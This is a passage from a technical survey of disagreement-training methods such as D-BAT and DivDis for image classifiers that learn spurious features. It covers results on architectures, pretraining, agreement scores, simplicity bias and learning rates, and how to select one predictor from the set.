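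Ordinary training should then lead each network to learn its own spurious rule, and the resulting network serves as D-BAT's first predictor. The second predictor has to disagree with the first on about 24,000 unlabelled images. In one version of these images, the true labels were always the opposite of what the MLP's rule predicts and were unrelated to the ResNet18's rule. In the other version, the two rules swapped roles. The table gives test accuracy on further images of the same kind.

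| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels reverse the MLP's rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| True labels reverse the ResNet18's rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network did well when contradicting its first predictor led to the true labels, and scored little better than chance otherwise. In a similar experiment with a vision transformer and a ResNet18, which network scored higher also depended on the images, though the transformer still reached 68.1% on those that suited the ResNet18.

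These results isolate architecture better than the comparison of pretrained networks does, because both networks started from random weights and were given the same images. They also show that the spurious ratio depends on the learner. The same unlabelled images had a ratio of 0 for one network's spurious rule and 0.5 for the other's, and D-BAT works best at 0. But Benoit and colleagues designed the rules to produce this effect, and relabelled images with the trained networks' own predictions to strengthen it. The experiment therefore shows that the best architecture can change with the unlabelled data, but not how often this happens in practice. Benoit and colleagues tested only D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly.

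### Training more than two predictors

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that a widely spread set of predictors is likely to include a good one. If so, a larger set might make up for a less suitable network. Benoit and colleagues tested this by taking the second-best network for each method and dataset and increasing the number of predictors, $K$, from two to five. The last column gives the best network's result with only two predictors.

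| Dataset, method and second-best network | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=4$ | $K=5$ | Best network, $K=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT, supervised ViT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis, MoCo-v2 | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT, MAE | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis, supervised ResNet50 | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

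The D-BAT rows report the score of the best predictor so far, so the score cannot fall as predictors are added. On Waterbirds-CC, the third, fourth and fifth predictors scored only about 45% each. DivDis trains all its heads together on a shared network, so adding heads changes the existing ones and can make the best of them worse.

Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC, using the supervised ResNet50, and accuracy fell as the number of heads grew. They did not try this with D-BAT because it would have required too much computation. Their preliminary explanation is that beyond about eight heads, training no longer reduces the disagreement penalty properly, because the penalty is an average over all pairs of heads. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, so two heads that copy each other add very little to the average.

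Benoit and colleagues' version of the objective makes this problem easy to see. If $L_i$ is the training loss of head $i$ and $\bar{A}$ is the average agreement over all pairs of heads on the unlabelled data, training minimises

$$L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_K + \alpha \bar{A}.$$

With $K$ heads, each head's training loss counts in full, but the penalty terms involving that head add up to $2\alpha/K$ times its average agreement with the others. This factor is $\alpha$ with two heads and $\alpha/32$ with 64, so the penalty on each head's agreement is weighted 32 times less relative to its training loss. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalising the most similar pair instead of the average. Until someone tests such a change, the fall in accuracy is evidence against simply adding heads to DivDis, but not against larger sets in general. The gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues, for instance, produced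 better clothing and vehicle classifiers with 96 models than with eight.

### Later pretrained models and other diversity losses

All ten networks use methods from 2022 or earlier and were pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Rubinstein and colleagues used a transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, although its architecture also dates from 2022. A single model reached 44.7% on ImageNet-R, and neither D-BAT nor DivDis improved on this, even with ideal selection from five models. But Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last two layers, which left the methods little room to change the features, and they did not compare several pretrained networks under the same conditions.

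Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested other losses for making networks differ, including one that penalises networks for representing the same examples as similar to each other. On images, linear classifiers trained on the combined features of these networks did substantially better on new distributions than classifiers trained on the features of independently trained networks. In language modelling, neither this loss nor several alternatives improved on independent networks, so a gain on images need not carry over to language models. The task, the architecture and the measure of success all changed between the two sets of experiments, so they do not show which change removed the benefit.

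### Does pretraining supply a preference or information?

Starting weights are part of the learning algorithm, so better pretraining counts as a better inductive bias. But as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, using a pretrained model also brings in the entire pretraining dataset. Here that dataset is ImageNet, about 1.28 million images whose labels include dozens of bird species. *NICO++* (2022), a benchmark of photographs taken in different settings, adds that ImageNet's varied backgrounds can give a network knowledge of settings that are meant to be new to it. For Waterbirds-CC, ImageNet may show waterbirds away from water, a combination the training set leaves out.

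Yu and colleagues measured how much pretraining contributes by comparing two ways of using a supervised ResNet50. Linear probing keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only the final layer, while fine-tuning trains the whole network. The table shows four test sets from Office-Home and PACS. The distance column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much the images differ from ImageNet.

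| Test images | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world photographs (Office-Home) | 57.0 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Clip art (Office-Home) | 92.3 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| Cartoons (PACS) | 148.5 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 209.7 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

On the photographs, which resemble ImageNet most, the network did better when it kept its pretrained features (linear probing) than when it adapted them to the training images. Benoit and colleagues tested their networks on these photographs, so much of their Office-Home accuracy probably comes from ImageNet. The advantage of linear probing remained when Yu and colleagues changed the architecture but disappeared with self-supervised weights, which suggests that it comes from the ImageNet labels. However, self-supervised features may contain the same information in a form that a single linear layer cannot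 use, so this result does not rule out a contribution from the images themselves.

The same question affects the comparison of architectures. With supervised pretraining, the ViT beat the ResNet50 by 17.6 points on Office-Home under ordinary training, but from scratch it was 5.3 points behind, so its advantage depends on ImageNet as well as the architecture. The MoCo-v2 and supervised ResNet50s share both an architecture and pretraining images, and with D-BAT the labels make a difference of more than 30 points on Waterbirds-CC. But training on labels both gives the network information about what birds look like and makes it respond to objects rather than scenery, so even this comparison does not separate information from preference.

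Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove when starting weights can affect a linear classifier's answers. Suppose that the training inputs all lie in a subspace $W$ and that the logistic loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then ends at

$$\hat w = w^* + \operatorname{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}},$$

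where $w^*$ depends only on the training data and the second term is the part of the starting weights at right angles to $W$. The starting weights therefore have no effect on inputs inside $W$, but they can change the answers outside it.

In the cow example, let the first coordinate be $-1$ for a cow and $+1$ for a camel, and the second $-1$ for grass and $+1$ for sand. A positive score means "camel". Every training photograph is either $(-1,-1)$ or $(1,1)$, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount. If the starting weights are $a$ for the animal and $b$ for the background, their difference stays $a-b$. A cow on sand is $(-1,1)$, and its final score is $b-a$. The classifier therefore classifies it as a cow only if the animal had the larger weight before training ($a > b$). A few mislabelled photographs would ensure that the loss has a minimum. If the training data also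 included cows on sand, the inputs would span the whole plane, and the starting weights would no longer affect the result.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining can help with inputs unlike any in the training data, but generally does not correct a bias among inputs that the training data cover. If so, pretraining should help more on Waterbirds-CC, which has no mismatched training examples, than on the original Waterbirds, which has 240.

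The linear example does not explain why pretraining matters so much to D-BAT. In that example, unlabelled photographs of cows on sand would push the second classifier towards "cow" whatever its starting weights, because the animal is the only other feature. With real photographs, the second classifier can disagree with the first in many ways. The ResNet50 trained from scratch scored 15.0% on Waterbirds-CC, which suggests that it mostly relied on something other than the bird to disagree. Pretraining probably makes the bird easier to use.

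An experiment with CelebA comes closer to separating the two contributions. In this dataset, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, to recognise blond hair. With all of CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was hardly better than they would expect from a network trained from scratch with the same average accuracy. They got a more robust classifier by fine-tuning on just 64 images, all of women, in which each photograph was paired with a copy edited to show the opposite hair colour. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs also became more robust, but they were much less accurate and carried over less well from women to men. The edited pairs taught the networks to use hair colour, while pretraining supplied features that also worked for men.

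## Measurements of which hypotheses neural networks prefer

Disagreement training can find a different predictor when the network's architecture or starting weights change, but test accuracy alone does not show which rules the network learns most readily. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) measured this more directly in *Task Discovery* by keeping the network fixed and searching for image labellings on which it generalises.

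### The agreement score

Suppose someone divides photographs into two classes, either by a rule or by tossing a coin for each photograph. A large network can fit the labels in both cases. Two networks trained from different random starting weights will agree on most new photographs if the labels follow a rule that the networks pick up easily, but they will agree little more often than chance if the labels are coin tosses, because each network memorises those labels in its own way.

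The agreement score measures how often this happens. Let $h$ be the labelling, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be two networks that the same training recipe produces from the labels that $h$ gives to the training images. The score is

$$\text{AS}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{h_1, h_2}\, P_x[h_1(x) = h_2(x)],$$

where $x$ is an unseen input and the expectation averages over the random choices in training. Computing it requires no labels for the unseen inputs.

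Atanov and colleagues first checked whether the score distinguishes meaningful labels from random ones. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared their answers on 5,000 others. The score was around 0.85 for 20 labellings that split the ten classes into two groups of five, and close to 0.5 for 20 random labellings, although the networks fit all the training labels in both cases. An MLP and a vision transformer had lower scores on the class-based labellings, but the gap remained. The gap also appeared when the networks differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the images, or only in the small irregularities of GPU arithmetic. With very few training images, however, the score for random labels rises. Atanov and colleagues suggest that the networks then stay close to their starting weights, so their agreement is weak evidence about the labels.

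A high score makes high accuracy possible but does not guarantee it. Let $\text{Acc}(g)$ be the average accuracy of the trained networks if the correct labels for the unseen images are $g$, and let $\hat g$ be the answer that most of these networks give to each image. Atanov and colleagues prove that, with two classes,

$$2\,\text{Acc}(g) - 1 \;\le\; \text{AS}(h) \;\le\; \text{Acc}(\hat g)$$

for every possible $g$. The lower limit holds because two networks that are both right must agree. If each is wrong on 10% of the images, then both are right on at least 80% of them, so the score is at least 0.8. For the upper limit, suppose that a share $p$ of the networks gives the majority answer to an image. Two networks then agree on it with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at most $p$.

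If $p$ is 0.9 for every image, the score is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. The networks' average accuracy is then 90% if the majority answers are all correct and 10% if they are all wrong. The score is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the correct labels.

### Searching for labellings that a network generalises on

Atanov and colleagues searched for labellings with high scores by letting another network, the task network, assign the labels. Each round trains two networks on these labels for 50 steps and measures how well their predictions agree. It then adjusts the task network's weights to increase the agreement. The scores after only 50 steps had a rank correlation of 0.92 with those after full training.

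Early versions of the search kept returning similar labellings, so the final version also penalises similarity among them. This penalty resembles the one in disagreement training, but the labellings do not have to fit any given training labels. For the ResNet-18, the search produced 32 labellings with scores similar to those of the class-based ones. On average, two of them matched on 51% of the images after allowing for swapped labels, where the minimum possible is 50%. The same network can therefore generalise on many unrelated labellings of one set of images.

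Some of the discovered labellings seemed to depend on colour. One separated images with blue sky or water from images with a lot of orange. Few of the discovered labellings resembled any grouping of the original classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, all the discovered labellings scored above 0.8, while class-based ones scored below 0.65. Atanov and colleagues suspect that this is because a random grouping of many classes often gives similar classes opposite labels.

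A rule can score highly even if people looking at examples would not notice it. Atanov and colleagues labelled each image by whether the green value of one particular pixel was above a threshold. This labelling scored about 0.98, and a trained network reached 96% accuracy on new images. Its accuracy hardly changed when they replaced all the other pixels with noise, but fell to 50% when they randomised only the chosen pixel, so the network had learned the actual rule.

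Agreement under a distribution shift does not identify the useful rules either. Atanov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their predictions on textures, satellite images, house numbers and noise. With the ResNet-18 and the MLP, the discovered labellings scored almost as highly on these images as on CIFAR-10, while the scores of the class-based labellings varied more. A rule about colour applies to any image, but a rule about animals and vehicles does not clearly apply to a picture of fabric. Stable predictions across several sources of data are therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the object.

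The search also showed that comparisons on human labels can make architectures look more alike than they are. On the class-based labellings, the scores of the ResNet-18 and the MLP correlated at 0.8. Adding the labellings discovered for the ResNet-18 lowered the correlation to 0.17.

In a variant of the search, the task network received features from SimCLR instead of raw pixels. Like MoCo-v2, SimCLR trains a network to match altered copies of an image, including copies with different colours. This search found labellings closer to the human classes, including one that grouped vehicles together across different backgrounds. The networks whose agreement determined the score still saw raw pixels, so the SimCLR features changed which labellings the search found but not the networks' own bias. The result also depends on someone deciding that colour should not matter. Atanov and colleagues similarly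 warn against using rotated copies if the desired labels depend on the viewing angle.

### Splits that turn a preference into errors

A discovered labelling can also show which of two rules a network follows when both fit the training data. In what Atanov and colleagues call an adversarial split, the training set contains the images on which the discovered labels match the human labels, and the test set contains the rest. In the terms used for disagreement training, the discovered labelling has a spurious ratio of 1 on the training images and 0 on the test images. The two sets are about the same size because the labels match on about half of the images.

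Networks trained on a random half of the images classified about 80% of the other half correctly. Benoit and colleagues report that accuracy fell to about 20% with an adversarial split, which left the images and labels unchanged. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks had clearly learned something that carried over to the test images. Their answers matched the discovered labelling about 80% of the time.

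The same method also works for problems with more than two classes, but the labelling it discovers then matches only groups of classes, and the correlation is partial. The table shows average test accuracy.

| Dataset | Random split | Adversarial split |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 78% | 41% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 94% | 42% |
| ImageNet | 59% | 29% |

For CelebA and ImageNet, Atanov and colleagues skipped the computationally intensive search and took the labels from an untrained network. They gave a network random weights, sorted the images by its output and gave each half of the list a different label. On CIFAR-10, such labellings scored about 0.85, as high as the human and discovered ones. On ImageNet, labels from an untrained network were enough to halve the accuracy.

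The scores also helped to predict which rule a network would learn. Atanov and colleagues made adversarial splits from all pairs of ten discovered and four human labellings. When one labelling scored clearly higher than the other, the trained networks tended to follow it. When the scores were close, the networks often followed neither and had an accuracy of about 50% on both. In most of these cases the networks still agreed with each other, so they had learned some third rule that also fit the training images. Disagreement training can fail in the same way, because a predictor that avoids the spurious feature may learn another unintended one.

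Atanov and colleagues point out that the link between the scores and the networks' choices is empirical and has no theoretical explanation. Their splits are also deliberately unfavourable, so they do not show how often real photograph collections have such a strong correlation with a rule that networks favour.

### What disagreeing predictors have in common

Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues shows that a diverse set can consist entirely of useless predictors, but it does not establish which predictors trained networks find. Benoit and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Task Discovery*, investigated this using the agreement score. They took a human labelling of CIFAR-10 and a discovered one, and kept only training images on which the two matched, while the labellings were unrelated on the unlabelled images. They then trained D-BAT and DivDis without pretraining.

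To score a predictor, they used its answers as labels for the training and unlabelled images, trained two new networks on those labels and compared them on further images. The score therefore measures how learnable the predictor's answers are and does not depend on whether the predictors in a set agree with each other. The baseline used the true labels on the training images and random labels on the unlabelled ones. The table also includes a second experiment on Waterbirds, with and without pretraining on ImageNet.

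| Source of the labels | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Waterbirds score | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labelling | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random on new images | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT, from scratch | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis, from scratch | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| D-BAT, pretrained | – | – | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, pretrained | – | – | 0.86 | 81.3% |

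On CIFAR-10, the disagreeing predictors scored almost the same as the true labelling and well above the random baseline, but their accuracy was only 57% to 60%. They had found learnable rules, but mostly not the one that determined the labels. DivDis did no better, even though the unlabelled images had a spurious ratio of 0.5, at which its penalty favours the true rule in the two-feature problem. With an MLP and a vision transformer, the disagreeing predictors scored between 0.85 and 0.90, higher than the true labelling (0.80 and 0.76), but their accuracy was still only 56% to 59%.

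These measurements show that the predictors are not like the arbitrary patterns in the proof of Proposition 2. Benoit and colleagues stress that the disagreement penalty could have pushed the networks towards answers with no learnable structure. But random labels are an easy baseline to beat. Even an untrained network's labels score about 0.85, so it is perhaps unsurprising that a trained network's labels score over 0.8. A more demanding test would compare disagreeing predictors with other network-made labellings that also fit the training data.

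In the Waterbirds experiment, pretraining raised the worst-group accuracy of DivDis by 52 points and D-BAT by 34 points, while the agreement scores fell slightly. A high score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy. The scores cannot show how pretraining changed the networks' bias, because Benoit and colleagues always measured agreement using networks that started from random weights. The scores show only that such networks can consistently learn the answers of both the better and the worse predictors.

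Without pretraining, the disagreeing predictors scored higher than the true labelling. With pretraining, their scores fell slightly, closer to the true labelling's 0.84. This would fit with pretraining helping the predictors to reach a rule about birds that an untrained network does not favour. The evidence is weak, because the differences are only 0.03 to 0.05, with standard deviations of up to 0.04.

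### Using the score to reverse a comparison of architectures

Benoit and colleagues also used agreement scores to design the CIFAR-10 experiment in which an MLP and a ResNet18 exchanged places. They needed two spurious rules, $h_{\text{MLP}}$ and $h_{\text{RN}}$, for which

$$\text{AS}_{\text{MLP}}(h_{\text{MLP}}) > \text{AS}_{\text{MLP}}(h_{\text{RN}}) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{AS}_{\text{RN}}(h_{\text{RN}}) > \text{AS}_{\text{RN}}(h_{\text{MLP}}),$$

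where the subscript of AS gives the architecture of the networks that measure the score. Both rules also had to score higher than the true labelling. Since networks tend to learn the rule with the higher score, these conditions should lead each architecture to its own spurious rule.

The unlabelled images in one version of the experiment had the four combinations of labels below. The last two columns show the answers that D-BAT's second predictor would give if it contradicted the first on every image.

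| True label | $h_{\text{MLP}}$ | $h_{\text{RN}}$ | Second MLP | Second ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second MLP would be right on every image and the second ResNet18 on half of them. Benoit and colleagues measured roughly these accuracies. As they varied the proportions of the two versions of the unlabelled images, the accuracies changed steadily from one extreme to the other.

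The vision transformer's results fit this argument less well. It scored 68.1% on the images that suited the ResNet18, well above the predicted 50%, so its two predictors cannot have followed the expected rules exactly.

Neither architecture favoured the true labelling in these experiments. An architecture may therefore perform well with D-BAT because its first predictor's errors happen to be useful.

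### Which cues networks choose

The discovered labellings are often hard to describe, so they do not show which recognisable features networks favour. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared named features, or cues, using training sets in which every cue predicted the label perfectly. For example, every object of one class might have the same colour, shape and size. The cues also had the same number of values, so any preference had to come from the network and the nature of the cues.

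The test images contained all combinations of the cues. For $K$ cues with $L$ values each, the accuracy of a network $f$ with respect to cue $k$ is

$$\text{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K} P[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k],$$

where $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is an image whose cues have the values $i_1$ to $i_K$. With three colours and three shapes there are nine combinations. A network that uses only colour gives the colour's class on all nine and the shape's class on the three where they coincide. Its accuracy is therefore 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape.

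One dataset contained images of simple shapes on a black background, varying in colour, shape, size and orientation. Colour accuracy was close to 100% for a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. The fully connected network and the transformer had accuracies of about 33.3% for the other cues, so they used almost nothing but colour. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour as a cue, the networks mainly used size.

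The other dataset, UTKFace, contains photographs of faces labelled with age, gender and ethnicity. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and this order held across ten random starts. The preference was weaker than the one for colour. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on images where all the cues matched, so the networks probably also used something that the dataset does not label. Ethnicity and colour were also the easiest features in the later experiments with generated images, which suggests that the order does not depend on one particular training recipe.

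The experiment shows that the networks' order of preference among cues does not depend on which cue a developer intends them to use. If the task were to recognise colours, the same bias would lead the networks to the intended rule. The experiment cannot show that networks prefer wrong features to right ones, because the cues were equally valid by design.

Scimeca and colleagues looked for an explanation in the networks' weights. To obtain networks that used a neglected cue, they trained on all combinations of cue values and labelled each image by that cue. The networks learned to use it, so the architectures could represent the neglected rules. Weight settings that use a preferred cue took up a far larger volume of the space of possible weights than those that use a neglected one, so training from a random starting point is more likely to reach them. The training loss also tended to change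 more slowly around them. Scimeca and colleagues related these volumes to the length of the shortest description of each cue, and found that their estimates of this length correlated well with the networks' preferences.

### Preferences before training

Untrained networks' labels score highly, which suggests that some of the bias exists before training. Atanov and colleagues also found that labels from two networks with different random weights matched on 68% of the images on average, compared with 51% for the discovered labellings. The result depends on how the random weights are drawn, and Atanov and colleagues caution that it does not hold for every choice of weights. The subtitle of *Neural Redshift* (2024), "Random Networks are not Random Functions", states the general idea.

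*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes this bias with the formula

$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that a network expresses the function $f$ before it sees any data, and $K(f)$ is the complexity of $f$, in the sense of its description length. The number of functions grows roughly as $2^K$ with their complexity, so a learner without such a bias would almost always end up with a very complex one. The formula counteracts this growth by making each individual complex function correspondingly less likely.

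Suppose the digit rule takes 20 bits to describe and the vehicle rule takes 50. The digit rule is then $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times more likely before training. If every training image pairs the same digit with the same vehicle, both rules fit the labels perfectly, so the data do not change this ratio. An idealised learner that chooses among the fitting functions in proportion to $P(f)$ would favour the digit rule by the same factor after a million such images as after ten.

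The same reasoning suggests that a disagreement penalty steers the learner away from the digit rule and towards the simplest other function that fits the labels and disagrees with that rule enough. This could be the vehicle rule or a shorter rule about some other part of the image, because the formula gives no extra weight to rules that describe the cause of the label.

This account rests mainly on a simple model system. Networks in practical use are too large for the probabilities to be calculated directly, but the paper argues that the same principles apply to them, citing strong similarities between them and the model system. It also allows for other sources of bias, including the optimiser. Making the bias towards simplicity much stronger proved difficult, and would not necessarily help, because a learner with too strong a bias has trouble finding complex functions when they are needed.

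### Changing the activation function

If the bias comes partly from the architecture, a developer can try to change it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit of a network applies to its input. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Earlier work had traced the simplicity bias to ReLU, so Teney and colleagues developed a method that learns a new activation function for each task.

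On several tasks, the learned activation functions outperformed ReLU by making complex solutions easier to reach. On image classification, however, the best learned functions were nearly identical to ReLU and to GeLU, a smoother alternative. Teney and colleagues conclude that the usual simplicity bias is close to optimal for image classification but not for every kind of problem.

Simplicity bias makes a network rely on digits instead of vehicles, but, judging by the result for images, it also seems to help on ordinary image tasks. Weakening it everywhere could therefore remove a network's reliance on one shortcut but make it worse at recognising objects. A bias towards complexity would not single out causal features either, since the causal feature is sometimes the simpler one.

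Learning an activation function also requires a way to judge the candidates, and held-out training data cannot provide one when a spurious feature fits every label. In the strict version of the cow example, the developer would have to supply photographs in which animal and background do not match for the search to select a function that makes the network rely on the animal. Teney and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to describe a network's bias than complexity alone.

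### Changing the learning rate

The optimiser offers another way to influence the choice, without a new architecture. At each step, gradient descent changes the weights $w$ according to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w \hat{\mathcal{L}}(w_t),$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average loss on a small batch of training examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied $\eta$ on tasks with a simple spurious feature and a harder feature that always indicates the correct label.

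Barsbey and colleagues' simplest task uses two strings of binary digits. The parity of the longer string (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones) determines the label, and the parity of the shorter string matches the label in 90% of the training examples. In Double MNIST, one of the image tasks, each image contains two digits. The dimmer digit determines the label, and the brighter one matches the label in 97.5% of the training images. They also tested coloured digits, corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, CelebA and Waterbirds.

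Across these datasets and several architectures and optimisers, networks trained with larger learning rates tended to be more accurate when the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. On Double MNIST, they were more likely to respond to the dim digit. Larger rates also made the networks easier to compress, and few other training settings improved both accuracy under this shift and compressibility so consistently. Barsbey and colleagues present evidence that the known benefits of large learning rates on standard image datasets come partly from this robustness, because those datasets contain rare or hidden spurious correlations.

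They trace the effect to confident wrong answers on the training examples that contradict the spurious feature. Confidence could matter because, with the usual cross-entropy loss and two classes, an example's pull on the network's scores is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. Suppose that 25 of 1,000 examples contradict the spurious feature and the network relies entirely on that feature.

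| Probability given to the spurious label | Total pull of 975 matching examples | Total pull of 25 contradicting examples | Share from contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 292.5 | 17.5 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 24.75 | 72% |

When the network is unsure, the matching examples contribute most of the gradient and strengthen its reliance on the spurious feature. Once it is confident, most of the remaining gradient comes from the 25 exceptions. If large steps make the network confident early, they may also lead it to use the harder feature sooner. The calculation leaves out much of what happens in a deep network, but it fits the mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues describe.

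Of the changes considered here, this one comes closest to favouring the intended feature, but only because the harder feature in these tasks fits every training label and the spurious one does not. The training data therefore already show which rule is better. If the brighter digit always matched the label and the dimmer one had exceptions, the same mechanism would push the network towards the brighter digit. When both features fit every label, as in Waterbirds-CC, there are no exceptions for the network to get wrong.

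## How one predictor is chosen from the set

The animal classifier and the background classifier both correctly label photographs held back from the training source, so their scores on those photographs cannot be used to choose between them. Even when two predictors' held-out scores differ, the wrong predictor may score higher. Teney and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which a blue background reliably indicates a bird, while shapes are more often ambiguous. A detector of blue backgrounds can then beat a detector of bird shapes on held-out photographs and still fail elsewhere.

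A user could set DivDis's two penalty weights using held-out training data, without target labels, but would still need further information to choose a head. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on the original Waterbirds with many combinations of the weights. Combinations that gave high accuracy on held-out training data also tended to give high worst-group accuracy on the target data, and the trend was similar on CelebA.

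### Labelling the images in dispute

DivDis usually gets this information from a few labels on the unlabelled images. It ranks each image $x$ by the total difference between the heads' predicted probabilities,

$$d(x) = \sum_{i \ne j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

and asks for labels on the $m$ images with the highest totals. It then keeps the head that gets the most of these right. For a camel on sand, where the animal head and the background head agree, $d(x)$ is close to zero, while a cow on sand gives a high value.

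With two heads and two classes, labels on other images would add nothing to the comparison. If the heads disagree on a share $D$ of the images, and head 1 is right on a share $p$ of those, then

$$\text{Acc}(h_1) - \text{Acc}(h_2) = D(2p - 1).$$

The images on which the heads disagree most may not be representative of the rest. If the heads differ most on photographs with a date printed in the corner, the head that does best on those photographs may not be the best overall. With only one label, an annotator's mistake can also lead to the wrong choice of head.

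A developer can instead label randomly chosen images, and can do so before training because the choice of images does not depend on the heads. Many of these labels will be uninformative. If a share $r$ of the animals stand on their usual ground, the chance that $m$ random labels include no mismatched animal is $r^m$. At $r = 0.5$, five labels have a 97% chance of including at least one mismatch. At $r = 0.95$, it takes 59 labels to reach a 95% chance.

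Lee and colleagues prove a general bound for random labels. Let $N$ heads have error rates $l_1 \le l_2 \le \dots \le l_N$ on the target distribution, and let $\Delta = l_2 - l_1$ be the gap between the best two. To select the best head with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to be from the true average. For one head, the measured error is off by more than $\Delta/2$ with a probability of at most $2\exp(-m\Delta^2/2)$. The probability that this happens to any of the $N$ heads is at most $N$ times as large. If it happens to none of them, the best head also has the lowest measured error. Setting $2N\exp(-m\Delta^2/2)$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

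For two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points, and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, the formula gives

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 4 - \ln 0.05)}{0.5^2} \approx 35.1,$$

so 36 labels are enough. With 64 heads and the same gap, the number rises only to 63, but with two heads and a gap of 10 points it rises to 877. The bound is cautious, since five labels are nearly always enough in the cow example with $r = 0.5$. A small gap also makes a mistake less costly, because the second-best head is then almost as good. The bound does not apply to labels on the most disputed images, which are not a random sample.

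In Lee and colleagues' experiments on images that pair digits with vehicles, one label for an image on which the two heads disagreed was enough to find the better head. Labels for 32 randomly chosen images also worked. For most other datasets, they used labels for 16 images on which the heads disagreed.

### Looking at what each predictor uses

A person can sometimes choose without any target labels. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the image regions behind a prediction, to a training image with a digit above a vehicle. Both heads predicted the same label, but Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one and the vehicle for the other. Anyone who knows that the vehicle determines the label can choose the second head from this one image. If a dataset already has outlines or boxes around its objects, a program could compare these with the highlighted regions instead.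 Teney and colleagues also found that the gradients of their collage models covered different tiles, and they suggest combining such gradient maps with expert knowledge.

These tests work well partly because the rival features occupy separate regions. In the coloured-digit task, colour and shape belong to the same pixels, so a map of important regions would look much the same whichever one the classifier uses. The person must also know which feature should determine the label, which may be unclear for a tumour or a satellite image.

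### Averaging all the predictors

Averaging the predictors avoids having to choose one, and it often works for ordinary ensembles because their members make partly unrelated mistakes. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Disagreement training instead aims to produce predictors that differ systematically.

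Suppose the animal classifier gives a cow on sand a 0.99 probability of being a cow, and the background classifier gives it 0.01. The average is 0.5, which favours neither label. If the animal classifier's probability were 0.95, the average would be 0.48, making the answer "camel". With one predictor on each side, the more confident one determines the answer, whether or not it uses the right feature. An average near 0.5 is still somewhat useful as a sign that the classifiers disagree about the image.

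Teney and colleagues' results show that averaging can help on one dataset and not on another. The table compares 64 independently trained models with 64 trained using the gradient penalty, on the human activities dataset and on PACS, which contains images in four styles.

| Dataset and training | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of averaged outputs | Accuracy of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
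| Activities, independent | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Activities, gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| PACS, independent | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS, gradient penalty | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

With the penalty, averaging added 1.7 points on the activities but lost 0.4 on PACS. Teney and colleagues say the gain on the activities is not a universal benefit of their method.

### Oracle selection

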